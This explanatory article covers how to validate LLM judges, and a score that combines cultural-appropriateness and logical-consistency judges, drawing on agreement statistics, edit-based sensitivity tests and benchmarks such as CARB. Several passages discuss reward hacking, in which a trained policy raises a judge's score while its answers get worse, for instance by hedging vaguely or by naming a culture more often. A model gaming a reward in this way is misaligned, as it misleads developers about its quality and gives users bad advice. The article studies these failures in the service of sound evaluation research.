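# Validating a Score That Combines Cultural Appropriateness and Logical Consistency

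## What it means to validate a score built from two judges

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce far more answers than people can read, so many developers use a second language model to evaluate the answers. This second model, called an LLM (large language model) judge or simply a judge, receives a question, an answer and written instructions, and returns a verdict. When quality has several aspects, a developer may use a separate judge to score each one, then combine the scores into a single number. For example, one judge might score cultural appropriateness, meaning whether an answer fits the customs of the people concerned, and another might score logical consistency.

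Validating the combined score means showing that it rises and falls with the quality it should measure. Developers usually also use the score to choose which answers to keep, or to train a model to produce more high-scoring answers. This makes validation harder, because both uses also favor answers that the judges mistakenly scored too high.

### Judges, rubrics and reward models

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a judge broadly, as a function that a language model implements to evaluate one or more inputs in a given context. The evaluation may be a score, a ranking, or a choice of the best candidates from a set. The model may be general-purpose or fine-tuned, meaning it has had further training. Its parameters stay fixed while it judges, and its instructions specify what to assess.

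A narrower kind of judge takes one prompt and one answer and returns one number for one property. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, write this as J: X × A → ℝ, where X is the set of possible prompts and A the set of possible answers. They built ten such judges, for properties ranging from truthfulness to conciseness.

A judge's rubric is the set of written criteria it applies, sometimes with a weight for each. The logical-consistency rubric of Sprejer and colleagues has five bands on a scale from 0.0 to 4.0. Answers that contradict themselves or argue in a circle fall in the lowest band, and the top mark requires every step of the argument to be explicit and justified. A direct contradiction caps the score at 0.9. Other rubrics in the set limit what each judge can score. For example, the truthfulness judge must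 not deduct marks for tone or usefulness, because other judges score those.

There are decent reasons to score aspects of quality separately. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, notes that evaluation metrics tend to concentrate on specific aspects of quality, and argues that clear, standard definitions of those aspects let different organisations understand each other's scores. Developers can also diagnose problems more easily, because they learn more from a low mark for logic than from a low mark for quality. Narrow scores are easier to check too, since people who know a country's customs can test the culture judge without any training in argument.

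A reward model, like a judge, outputs a score. Developers train it for this purpose, then use its scores to select another model's answers or to train that model, which is called the policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, distinguish two types. A classifier-based reward model is a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, and it is trained on pairs of answers to give the preferred answer the higher number. A generative reward model first writes an assessment or compares the answers in words, which makes it hard to tell apart from a judge. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do much the same work, since both take generated text and return a measure of its quality. The key difference, for Gehrmann, is that metrics tend to specialise,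 while reward models tend to cover many tasks. Developers also use metrics to monitor a model and reward models to improve it. A team can therefore build a judge for its quarterly report and later use it in training without changing the rubric.

### Four answers about a farewell gift

In an example from *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a departing colleague at a workplace farewell in Germany receives a gift from the group and asks a chatbot whether to open it in front of everyone. The paper treats opening it on the spot as the appropriate act. The four answers below and their scores are invented. Both judges score from 0 to 1.

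| Answer | Advice | Culture score (invented) | Logic score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Open it now; weak argument | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| X | Thank everyone warmly and open it later in private; polite, tidy argument | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Y | Open it now; sound argument | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Z | Customs vary, so do what feels comfortable | 0.6 | 1.0 |

W's only reason is that everyone likes presents. X's reasoning is that opening a gift in public might embarrass the givers, so a considerate person would wait. That conclusion follows from the premise, and the logic judge is not instructed to check whether the premise holds in a German office. Y's reason is that the givers will want to see the gift opened, and it loses some marks for leaving a step unstated. Z gets full marks for logic because it makes so few claims that it can hardly contradict itself.

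### Joining the scores

A chatbot can send only one reply, and scoring each answer separately on culture and logic does not determine which one to send. W scores higher than Y on culture but lower on logic, and Y compares with Z in the same way. To rank the answers, someone has to decide how much of one property to trade for the other. Standard training methods require the same decision because they use one reward for each answer.

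The need for a single number also arises in expert orchestration, which Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Beyond Monoliths*. They argue for using thousands of specialised models instead of relying on a few very large general-purpose ones. Independent judges assess the models on separate qualities such as factual accuracy, legality and ethics, and a program called a router uses these assessments and the user's priorities to send each query to a suitable model. Some routers predict the best model before any has answered. Others collect several answers and keep the one that the judge scores highest, or run models one at a time and stop at the first answer whose score passes a threshold. Such a threshold requires a single score, but Quirke and colleagues leave how to combine several judges' scores as an open research question.

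Faustino took up the question with three colleagues at a 48-hour hackathon on expert orchestration, and named it the "judge joining problem" in a post on the Alignment Forum. There are judges J₁ to Jₜ, each of which maps a prompt x and an answer a to a number. The task is to choose a function f: ℝᵗ → ℝ, so that the system's verdict on the answer becomes

f(J₁(x, a), J₂(x, a), …, Jₜ(x, a)).

The function f is the combining rule, and its output is the combined score. Faustino considers the average, the minimum, the maximum, and conditional rules, such as using the first judge's score if it exceeds some level and the second judge's otherwise. The maximum seems risky to him because a single faulty judge that gives high marks to bad answers would determine the combined score by itself. His team instead learned f from examples.

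Faustino gives two reasons for wanting several judges. A model might learn a trick that fools one judge, and he expects a panel to be harder to fool. He also expects biases to cancel out, given enough different and independent judges. Sprejer and colleagues, including Faustino, are more guarded in a later paper, where they write that combining judges can dilute the quirks of each one but also risks correlated mistakes. The experiments could not show whether the panel tracks human opinion, because their "true" scores came from a language model playing characters such as a professor, a parent and a sceptic.

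For a panel of two, the hope that biases cancel is weak on arithmetic alone. Suppose that every judge errs by a random amount with the same spread σ, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The error of the average of t judges then has spread

σ · √((1 + (t − 1)ρ) / t).

If one judge's errors have a spread of σ, averaging ten independent judges reduces the spread to about 0.32σ. Averaging two reduces it only to 0.71σ, or to 0.87σ if their errors correlate at 0.5. These figures overstate the benefit here because they assume that all the judges estimate the same quantity, and a culture judge and a logic judge do not. If the culture judge overrates polite answers such as X, the logic score cannot correct this. Averaging the two scores halves the effect of the bias on the combined score, but it also halves the effect of the culture judge's sound verdicts.

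### The score and the thing it stands for

A score's target property is what a developer wants it to measure. Psychologists use the term "construct", which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Cultural appropriateness and logical consistency are both constructs. A judge's score is a proxy, a measurable number that stands in for the construct.

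Several decisions separate the two, and *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) sets them out using a four-level scheme from the social sciences. The first level, the background concept, covers everything people might mean by, say, good manners. The systematised concept is the one definition the evaluator commits to; for the gift, perhaps "the advice describes an act that most people at a German workplace would expect". The indicator is the judge and its rubric, and the score is the 0.8 that answer Y receives. With two judges, the developer goes through the scheme twice and must then define what the combined score measures. It could be general quality, fitness to send without a human check, or the chance that the user comes away well advised. Until the developer picks one of these targets, there is nothing to validate the combined score against.

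The comparison also needs a gold measure, the best independent estimate of the target property that the developer can get. The developer must not use it for selection or training. For the culture score, a panel of people who have worked in German offices could supply this measure by rating the answers without seeing the judges' scores.

Reliability is how consistently a judge gives the same score when nothing relevant has changed. If Y receives 0.8 for culture on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday, or drops to 0.5 after a rewording that doesn't change the advice, the judge is unreliable. A reliable judge can still be wrong, as it would be if it gave X 0.9 for culture every time.

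*Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. Specialists in educational and psychological testing go further and judge validity for a particular use of the scores. A history of their professional handbook, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, by the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS, 2015) connects this view with the 1999 edition, which treated validity and reliability as properties of score interpretations for their intended uses, not of the test itself. The handbook's chapter *Validity* gives the example of a conscientiousness test, which might be used in counselling, hiring or basic research. Each use shapes the interpretation that needs support, and validation means building and weighing arguments for and against that interpretation.

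Chehbouni and colleagues apply the same view to judges. They argue that the usual check, correlation with a reference score, covers one aspect of validity, and that a full evaluation would also weigh the consequences of using the scores. *Dear Algo* (2026), an account of a search and recommendation system, says that validating a judge covers a specific combination of model and version, prompt, rubric, scale, text-generation settings and threshold. For a combined score, validation covers all of these for both judges, plus the rule for combining their scores. A team that switches the logic judge to a newer model can't assume that the earlier evidence still applies.

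How developers use a score matters so much because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. In machine learning the usual result is reward hacking, in which the policy raises the proxy without raising the target property, or even while lowering it. A model trained on the logic score alone could learn to commit to as little as Z does. Gehrmann thinks an unhackable reward model is probably impossible. The practical question is then how much optimisation pressure developers can apply, by selecting or training for a score, before it stops tracking the target.

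### Reporting, selecting and training

Reporting is the least demanding use of a score. A developer averages the score over thousands of answers, then publishes the result or uses it to compare two models. Random errors on single answers largely cancel out, and a bias that raises both models' scores equally doesn't affect the comparison. But a bias that favours one model's style distorts it, so even reporting requires some evidence beyond overall agreement.

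A score used for best-of-N selection has to meet a stricter requirement. The system generates N answers to the same question and keeps the one with the highest score, so the score has to order answers that may be very similar. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Across the whole set, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, a figure many teams would accept. Yet choosing the answer with the highest judge score achieved only 21 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick, and it found the best of the four answers 31.6 percent of the time.

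Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts drew good answers from every candidate and others drew poor ones, and the judge's scores followed those differences, which don't help in choosing among four answers to one prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27, and the judge gave identical scores to two thirds of the pairs of answers. When Landesberg had the same model compare two answers directly, the share of the possible improvement captured rose from 21 to 61 percent on a set of matched pairs, although some easy pairs inflate these figures. Only the way of asking had changed, which supports the point that validation covers the whole instrument. Landesberg grants that overall correlation may be enough for comparing models across many prompts, and leaves repeated optimisation outside the study's scope.

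Training is the hardest test of the score, because the policy changes step by step toward whatever earns reward and may come to write answers unlike any the developer used to validate the judge. Yuan and colleagues used one general-purpose reward model, from the Skywork family, both to select among answers and to train a small model. When it selected among eight answers, the result on CultureForest, a test of open-ended cultural advice, was slightly worse than a random pick (56.0 points against 56.9). When it served as the training reward, the small model's score on the same test fell from 56.2 to 24.0. On the researchers' own test, NormCompass, the same training run appeared to help, raising the score from 3.27 to 3.52 on a five-point scale. The selection and training experiments used different pools of answers, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but the gap is far too wide to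 be explained by that difference.

Evidence from a benchmark can carry over to training, but this needs to be checked. Zhang and colleagues tested their cultural awareness benchmark in two ways. They had 20 reward models each pick from 16 answers per question, and then trained a policy with each of 17 reward models. In the selection experiment, higher scores on the cultural benchmark correlated strongly with better results, while scores on M-RewardBench, an established multilingual benchmark for reward models, correlated weakly. Higher scores on the cultural benchmark also went with better results in training, where they accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation in the policies' results, compared with less than 10 percent for M-RewardBench.

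## Testing one automated judge

A developer should test how well each judge works alone before combining the two. The same tests apply to a judge of cultural appropriateness, logical consistency or any other property.

### Agreement with human labels

Developers usually test a judge by having people label a set of answers, having the judge score the same answers, and counting how often the two match. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) did this for 21 judges on three public benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. One of the benchmarks, MT-Bench, has 2,391 comparisons in which experts picked the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie. The judges matched the experts' choice 79 to 85 percent of the time.

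A match rate can look good for bad reasons. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are acceptable. A judge that accepts everything agrees with 80 percent of the labels without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. For the judge that accepts everything, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.8, so κ is 0.

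The best judge on MT-Bench by this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 84.9 percent of the labels but had a kappa of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. If the three labels are about equally common, pₑ is about one third, and 85 percent agreement still gives a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the match rate leaves out every comparison that the experts called a tie. An agreement rate of 85 percent therefore means little unless the developer also states which items it covers.

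Agreement on one benchmark is also a poor guide to agreement on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels record preferences, but came 20th of 21 on JudgeBench, where they record whether an answer is correct. Repeating the test on the same answers doesn't reveal a bias that affects every run in the same way. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for giving the same verdicts on repeated runs, but when it saw every pair of answers in both orders, the first-placed answer's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from an even split.

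### Labels that a surface reader can guess

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a fault in the labels that developers use to check judges. They trained simple predictors on five public sets of these labels. The predictors were given an answer's length, counts of features such as punctuation and hedging words, and strings of three to five characters. They could not compare an answer's claims with the evidence for them, although the character strings carry traces of content.

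Four of the sets contain pairs of answers, and the predictor had to predict which answer in each pair was labelled better. Random guessing would be right half the time. The predictor was right on 54.7 percent of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4 percent in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4 percent in MT-Bench. In the fifth set, HelpSteer2, answers are rated one at a time, so there is no comparable figure.

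RewardBench shows how hard such leaks are to prevent. It limited the length of the preferred answers so that a judge could not succeed by favouring long ones. But Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter answer is correct on 59.7 percent of pairs in the released set.

A judge's 85 percent on MT-Bench should therefore be compared with about 67 percent, rather than with the 50 percent of a coin toss. This doesn't prove that judges rely on length. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length stayed below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But a judge's agreement score alone can't rule out reliance on length. Chen and colleagues suggest also reporting validation power, which is the agreement that people reach on a label set minus the agreement of the best surface predictor. Where this difference is close to zero, even very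 high agreement is no evidence that the judge works.

The MT-Bench result may mean that the labels are a poor record of quality, or that people really prefer answers with certain surface features, such as greater length. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and either one is a problem for a developer who wants to measure something narrower than preference. For example, if the answers that a German panel rated highly all happened to be long, a culture judge that only counted words would pass the test.

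### Edits that should matter and edits that should not

Another approach is to change answers in known ways and see whether the verdict responds. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on an answer x, and let T be an edit that turns x into Tx. A harmless edit leaves the target property alone, so the correct verdict stays the same. A meaningful edit changes the target property, and with it the correct verdict, while altering as little else as possible. Chen and colleagues define two quantities:

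S = Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] over harmless edits,

R = Pr[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)] over meaningful edits.

S is the judge's invariance, and R is its sensitivity. Whether an edit is harmless depends on the property being scored. Making a text more formal should change its score for tone but not its score for logic. The size of an edit doesn't determine whether it is harmless, since replacing "some" with "all" can change a claim more than rewriting a paragraph does.

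A judge that gives every answer the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both are useless, but the first would get a perfect score on a test of S alone. Averaging S and R doesn't help, because both judges would get 0.5.

More generally, neither number limits the other. Harmless and meaningful edits are separate cases, so for any two shares s and r, one can define a judge that keeps its verdict on a share s of the harmless edits and changes it on a share r of the meaningful ones. Such a judge is artificial, since it would have to distinguish the two kinds of edit. But because it is possible, no amount of evidence that a judge ignores formatting, wording and order can show that it responds to the property it should measure.

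The formula for R counts any change of verdict as sensitivity, even when a judge raises its score for a spoiled answer. With numerical scores, it is better to count only changes in the right direction. The developer also has to decide how large a change in score must be to count. A lower threshold raises R but reduces S, so a fair comparison of two judges keeps S about the same for both.

### How sensitive judges are

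Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) measured the sensitivity of judges two years before Chen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had done so. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* also tested whether judges leave the score unchanged when an edit does not warrant a different one. Of its 2,400 edited answers, 516 deserved the same score as the original. The rest contained a fault, vetted by people, such as a wrong number, a false fact or a broken sequence of events. On average the five judges missed more than half of the faults, and sometimes a judge described the fault correctly in its explanation but did not lower the score.

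Chen and colleagues tested newer judges on a subtler property, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some meaningful edits widened a claim, for instance from one region to all regions, and others made it more certain, such as by deleting "may". The harmless edits changed only format, register or the order of clauses.

A study like this becomes circular if a language model decides which edits are meaningful, because the test then measures whether the judge agrees with that model. The researchers therefore used one family of models to write the edits, another to check that facts and style had stayed the same, and a third group, unrelated to either, as judges. To decide what each edit had done, three human annotators compared the two versions of each claim, without knowing which was the original, and said whether either one claimed more than the evidence allowed. The researchers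 dropped any type of edit on which pairs of annotators agreed less than 75 percent of the time. They kept 246 meaningful and 96 harmless edits out of 478.

Results from an early version of the pipeline show why it needed people. In that version, the checking model could reject edits that it judged not to widen the claim, and it rejected all 12 sound edits that made a claim more certain. Each time, it detected the change but classified it as unimportant. A test set filtered this way would contain only changes that models easily recognize as widening a claim.

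At settings where every judge had an S of at least 0.90, the seven judges on average kept their verdict on about 19 of 20 harmless edits (S = 0.945) but changed it on fewer than one in three meaningful ones (R = 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, with an R of 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout was the least, with 0.093. The judges caught 38 percent of the edits that widened a claim and 26 percent of those that made it more certain, and all seven caught a larger share of the widening edits.

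The study covers four domains, but all its edits concern a single property of English scientific sentences, and the judges are mostly small, cheap models. The average S probably overstates the judges' performance, because it excludes edits that change length. The researchers dropped those edits because the annotators could not agree on whether padding a sentence changed its claim. They expected that letting several judges vote would raise S without changing R, but they have not yet tested this.

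Low sensitivity also occurs outside scientific claims. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), a tool for auditing judges, tested them on solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-5.6 Luna was right about 96 to 97 percent of the original solutions and changed its verdict after only 0.7 percent of harmless edits. Those two figures alone would make the judge look nearly perfect, but it caught only 41 percent of the solutions damaged by one model, Qwen 3.8 Max, and 55 percent of those damaged by another, Kimi K3.

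The gap between 41 and 55 percent also shows that R depends on both the judge and the set of edits. Across all the judges and tasks, changing the model that wrote the edits shifted the detection rate by 7.5 points on average and the false alarm rate by only 0.5. Another model checked these edits, so some of the misses may be edits that did no real damage. Human review can find such failures. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a model inserted violations into 16 records of AI agents at work, and reviewers had to correct 14 of them.

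Low sensitivity is the more dangerous fault for a developer who uses the score for selection or training. If weakening the target property in an answer usually leaves the score unchanged, a policy can lose that property without losing any reward.

### Four kinds of validity

The tests so far cover different parts of what measurement theory calls construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought a list of these parts into machine learning, and four of them concern a single judge most directly:

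- Face validity: the scores look plausible. If answer X, which advises opening the gift later, got the top culture score, anyone who knew German offices would suspect a fault.
- Content validity: the judge and its rubric cover the whole of the target property. A culture rubric that asked only about polite wording would leave out whether the advice itself was right.
- Convergent validity: the scores agree with other sound measures of the same property, such as a panel's ratings.
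- Discriminant validity: the scores don't follow properties that the judge should ignore, such as length, or, for a culture judge, the quality of the argument.

Agreement with human labels is evidence of convergent validity, but that evidence is only as good as the labels. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SummEval, a set of news summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. The original raters assessed fluency by whether individual sentences were well written, and scored five summaries side by side from 1 to 5. Later studies that tested judges against these ratings used other definitions of fluency, or none, and scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. A correlation between the two sets of scores is hard to interpret when the judge and the human raters were given different instructions.

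The edit tests supply some of the missing evidence. A high S is evidence of discriminant validity for the features that the harmless edits changed. R shows whether the score responds to the target property at all, and a low R on one type of edit suggests that the judge misses part of that property. Testing one judge cannot show whether its scores are distinct from another judge's.

### Verdicts that depart from the rubric

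Even a good rubric is no guarantee that the judge's final verdict follows it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked four judges to compare pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict. They tested how well the five ratings f₁ to f₅ predicted the overall verdict o, using the equation

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + ε,

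where the βs are the weights that fit best and ε is whatever the ratings leave unexplained. They also fitted a more flexible version with squares and products of the ratings, and kept the better result.

The five ratings left 26 percent of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdict unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they left 71 percent unexplained when the model reasoned before answering, and between 87 and 91 percent when it didn't. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges fail to follow their rubrics.

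That may be too harsh. The judges had instructions to consider how much each criterion should count for each question, and an equation with fixed weights treats this permitted variation as unexplained. The judges are also old by now, and the study used a single benchmark, Arena-Hard Auto. Still, flexible weights seem unlikely to account for all of the 90 percent. If a rubric has several criteria, it is safer to have the judge score each one and let ordinary software calculate the total. The developer then knows how the total was calculated, although the separate scores may still be wrong.

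### Statistics that describe the answers instead of the judge

Human labels are expensive, so it is tempting to use statistics that need none. Classical test theory, the mathematics behind school and psychological tests, offers several. Its KR-20 coefficient measures whether the items of a test hang together, in the sense that people who get one item right also tend to get the others right. For K items marked right or wrong,

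KR-20 = K/(K − 1) · (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²),

where pⱼ is the share of people who got item j right, and s² is the variance of their total scores.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows what can go wrong when answers replace people and checklist lines replace test items. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions so that the correct yes-or-no verdict on each of ten checklist lines was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and returned usable verdicts for 180 of them, with 4.7 percent of its verdicts wrong. The KR-20 of the judge's verdicts was 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 for the correct verdicts.

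A developer who read 0.52 as the judge's reliability would therefore mark down a flawless judge just as much as a flawed one. KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, Zhu raised it from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only that spread. A single judge with a single prompt marked every answer, so the formula has no term for the judge, and the data can't separate the judge's errors from real differences between answers.

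With a pass mark of five lines out of ten, the judge made the right pass-or-fail decision 92.8 percent of the time. Two other statistics resemble this accuracy figure but measure different things. The dependability index, which compares average squared distances from the pass mark, was 0.60. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates whether an answer would still pass or fail under a different sample of checklist lines, was 0.81. Error-free verdicts scored lower on both, at 0.54 and 0.78.

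Zhu learned far more from simply counting the judge's errors against known answers. The judge accepted 10.4 percent of the points that were missing from an answer, but rejected only 0.1 percent of those that were present. These rates come from one judge on artificial answers, so they may differ for other judges or real answers. But leniency matters to anyone who selects answers by score, because overrated answers are more likely to be chosen.

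### A procedure for one judge

The following steps put these tests in order:

1. Define the target property and the use of the score, and ask people who know the subject whether the rubric covers that property.
2. Have people label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's scores. Report the match rate, kappa, the rates of false acceptance and false rejection, and the agreement of a predictor that sees only surface features.
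3. Have the judge score the same unedited answers several times. Use the variation between runs to decide how large a move will count as a change, before looking at any edits.
4. Make harmless and meaningful edits, using a model from a different family than the judge. Let people confirm what each edit did, and discard those on which they disagree.
5. Report S and R together, with separate results for each type of edit.
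6. Repeat the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the rubric changes.

In an invented example of step 5, a developer takes 100 sound answers to etiquette questions, including answer Y, and makes one harmless edit and one meaningful edit to each. For Y, the harmless edit splits the text into two paragraphs, and the meaningful one changes "open it now" to "open it at home". All the meaningful edits make the advice worse, so the culture score should fall. The developer counts score changes of at least 0.1.

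| Edits (invented results) | Score falls | No change | Score rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmless | 4 | 94 | 2 |
| 100 meaningful | 41 | 52 | 7 |

S is 94/100 = 0.94. By the formula of Chen and colleagues, R is (41 + 7)/100 = 0.48, but seven of those moves went the wrong way, so the judge marked down only 0.41 of the spoiled answers. With 100 pairs, the 95 percent margin of error on that share is about plus or minus ten points. Despite an S that would look excellent in a report, the judge would give a best-of-N system no clear reason to prefer the original over its spoiled copy in 59 of the 100 pairs.

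## Testing a cultural-appropriateness score

### Whose norms count

If a developer tests the score by editing an answer and checking how the score changes, someone has to judge whether the edit made the advice worse. For advice about a gift, that judgment depends on whom the developer asks and what occasion they have in mind, so the developer has to settle both before collecting labels.

"Appropriate in Germany" is too vague to label. The developer needs to specify a reference group, meaning the people whose expectations define the right answer, such as people who have worked in a German office in the last five years. The developer also needs to specify the situation. In the running example, colleagues hand over a group gift at a farewell and stand around watching. The same panel might give different advice if one colleague had left the gift on the desk with a note. Yuan and colleagues vary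 the situation in their test questions by having a language model propose up to three settings for each norm, which differ in time, place and the relationship between the people. Each setting became a scenario that makes the norm relevant without stating it.

Norms also differ in strictness. *CultureForest* (2026) contrasts the ban on pork in Muslim communities with the use of chopsticks in China, where a fork is fine in some places, such as a steakhouse. The benchmark, which is the source of the open-ended test on which a small model's score collapsed after training, gives half as much weight to norms that people may sometimes break.

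Members of the same group also disagree with each other. A developer can use the majority view, but that treats a 51 to 49 split as if it were unanimous. Dropping contested questions makes the test set cleaner, but it leaves the judge untested where users may need the most careful advice. A developer can also keep the spread of opinion and set the target as the share of the reference group who would find the advice acceptable, which suits a score between 0 and 1. Under that definition, answer X's culture score of 0.3 predicts that three in ten members would accept opening the gift later, and a panel can check this.

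### Rubrics written with the community

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) let members of a culture define cultural appropriateness themselves. The study is about images, but most of its steps would work for written advice. The researchers held workshops with 10 blind or partially sighted people in the UK, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. Participants looked at images of objects from their own culture, such as a guide cane or a Kerala racing boat, and said which ones could represent the object in public and why. The researchers turned these reasons into rubrics of 5 to 10 yes-or-no criteria. An image counts as appropriate only if it meets them all.

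The participants had knowledge that a language model lacked. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a rubric for a braille notetaker, the rubric required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Participants also had preferences, which a model can't infer from facts about the object. Notetakers come with either braille or ordinary keyboards, and the participants wanted pictures to show the braille kind.

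They disagreed with one another on 33 percent of the workshop images. The researchers left contested criteria out of the rubrics, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape, and they acknowledge that this can reproduce the dominant view within a community. The finished rubrics matched the majority verdict on over 80 percent of the workshop images, but that figure is inflated because the researchers had used the same verdicts to write the rubrics.

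The score also depends on whether the judge can apply the rubrics correctly. GPT-4o applied them to 50 new images of each object, and its overall verdicts agreed with a researcher's on 78 to 88 percent of the images. But few of the images were appropriate, so for five of the six objects, a judge that rejected every image would have agreed with the researcher at least as often as GPT-4o did. The researcher rejected every image of a racing boat, but GPT-4o accepted 17 percent of them.

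The results for individual criteria are more informative. GPT-4o agreed with the researcher 98 percent of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39 percent on whether dots formed valid braille. The communities considered many of the criteria with low agreement highly important. GPT-4o is an old model, but a developer can break down any judge's results by criterion.

### Comparing scores between cultures

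Scores from different cultures are comparable only if the judge works alike in each, a condition that psychologists call measurement invariance. Suppose that q is an answer's true appropriateness, as its own reference group sees it, and that the judge's average score for such answers is

s = a + bq.

Here a is a constant added to every answer's score, and b is how strongly the score responds to real differences. In this simple model, measurement invariance means that a and b are the same for every culture.

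In an invented example, the judge has a = 0 and b = 1 for questions about Germany. For questions about Japan it has a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, perhaps because it gives credit for polite wording and is less accurate about the customs. A chatbot's answers have a true appropriateness of 0.6 for Germany and 0.4 for Japan. The judge gives both sets 0.6, so the chatbot seems to serve both cultures equally well. If the developer then improves both sets by 0.2, the German score rises to 0.8 but the Japanese score rises only to 0.7, so the same improvement looks smaller for the culture that the chatbot serves worse.

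This matters when a developer averages scores across cultures or applies the same pass mark to all of them, but not when choosing among several answers to one German question. In training, the method that Yuan and colleagues use compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question. A constant advantage for one culture therefore largely cancels out, but the judge's errors about Japanese customs do not.

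To test for invariance, a developer can collect answers that panels in each culture rated the same and check whether the judge also gives them the same score. The panels must use the scale in the same way, which is a reason to ask members whether the advice is acceptable instead of asking them to rate it out of ten. Benchmark results by country can't replace this test. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in four countries, warns against using its country scores to compare how well judges understand different cultures, because the errors differ in kind and difficulty.

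### Content and surface in CARB

CARB, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built for reward models, covers ten cultures, each with its own language, and four areas: everyday knowledge, values, safety and language use. Each of its 8,576 best-of-N sets contains a question, one good answer and three bad ones, so a random pick is right 25 percent of the time. Strong language models wrote the good answers using the relevant cultural facts, which the researchers supplied. For the bad answers, the researchers deliberately gave models facts that didn't match the question. Three annotators checked 200 sets per culture and agreed on more than 80 percent.

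The best reward model, Qwen3-235B, picked the good answer 76.5 percent of the time on average. It scored 83.4 percent on the German sets and 69.9 percent on the Arabic ones. This gap could come from the model or the questions. The models did best on safety and worst on values.

The researchers then edited answers to find out what drives the scores. They took 100 answers for each of three cultures (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish) and made four versions of each answer. The first changed the central cultural content but kept any words that name the culture. The second removed those words, the third changed the language of the answer, and the fourth rephrased it. A sound culture judge's score should change a lot for the first version and little for the others.

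Only three of the ten reward models did so, and they had the highest CARB scores. They were the best of the five classifier-based models and the best two of the five generative ones. The other seven models' scores changed more when the surface changed than when the content did. A policy trained on such a model could earn reward by naming the culture more often while its advice stayed wrong.

Two details weaken the result. For the generative models, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer instead of prompting it to rate the answer, and rephrasing a text can change its probability even when the model would rate the advice the same. A change of language also isn't always superficial, since a user who writes in Spanish expects a reply in Spanish. But the classifier-based models, which output a score directly, showed the same pattern.

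In a further experiment relevant to invariance, Zhang and colleagues translated answers into all ten languages and scored each translation against the original question. Stronger models were more consistent, but every classifier-based model they tested still had some language imbalance, and two favoured English.

As described in the first section, CARB scores predicted how well 17 reward models would work in training (r² above 0.6), while scores on M-RewardBench, a translated version of a general English benchmark, barely did (r² below 0.1). But GPT-4o wrote and translated many of CARB's questions, and it also rated the trained policies on two of the three final tests. CARB scores also strongly predicted results on the third test, which consists of exam questions with known answers.

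Still, r² only compares the reward models with one another, and it would be just as high if all 17 had made the policy worse. A good CARB score is therefore a reason to prefer one reward model to another, but it doesn't guarantee that training with that model will improve the policy.

To reduce the influence of surface features on scoring, the researchers developed Think-as-Locals, which trains a generative reward model to write out cultural criteria before it compares two answers. The model receives +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, plus a bonus for criteria that make the correct verdict more probable than it would be without them. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 62.6 to 78.8 percent. When the researchers repeated the edits, surface features had much less influence on the trained model.

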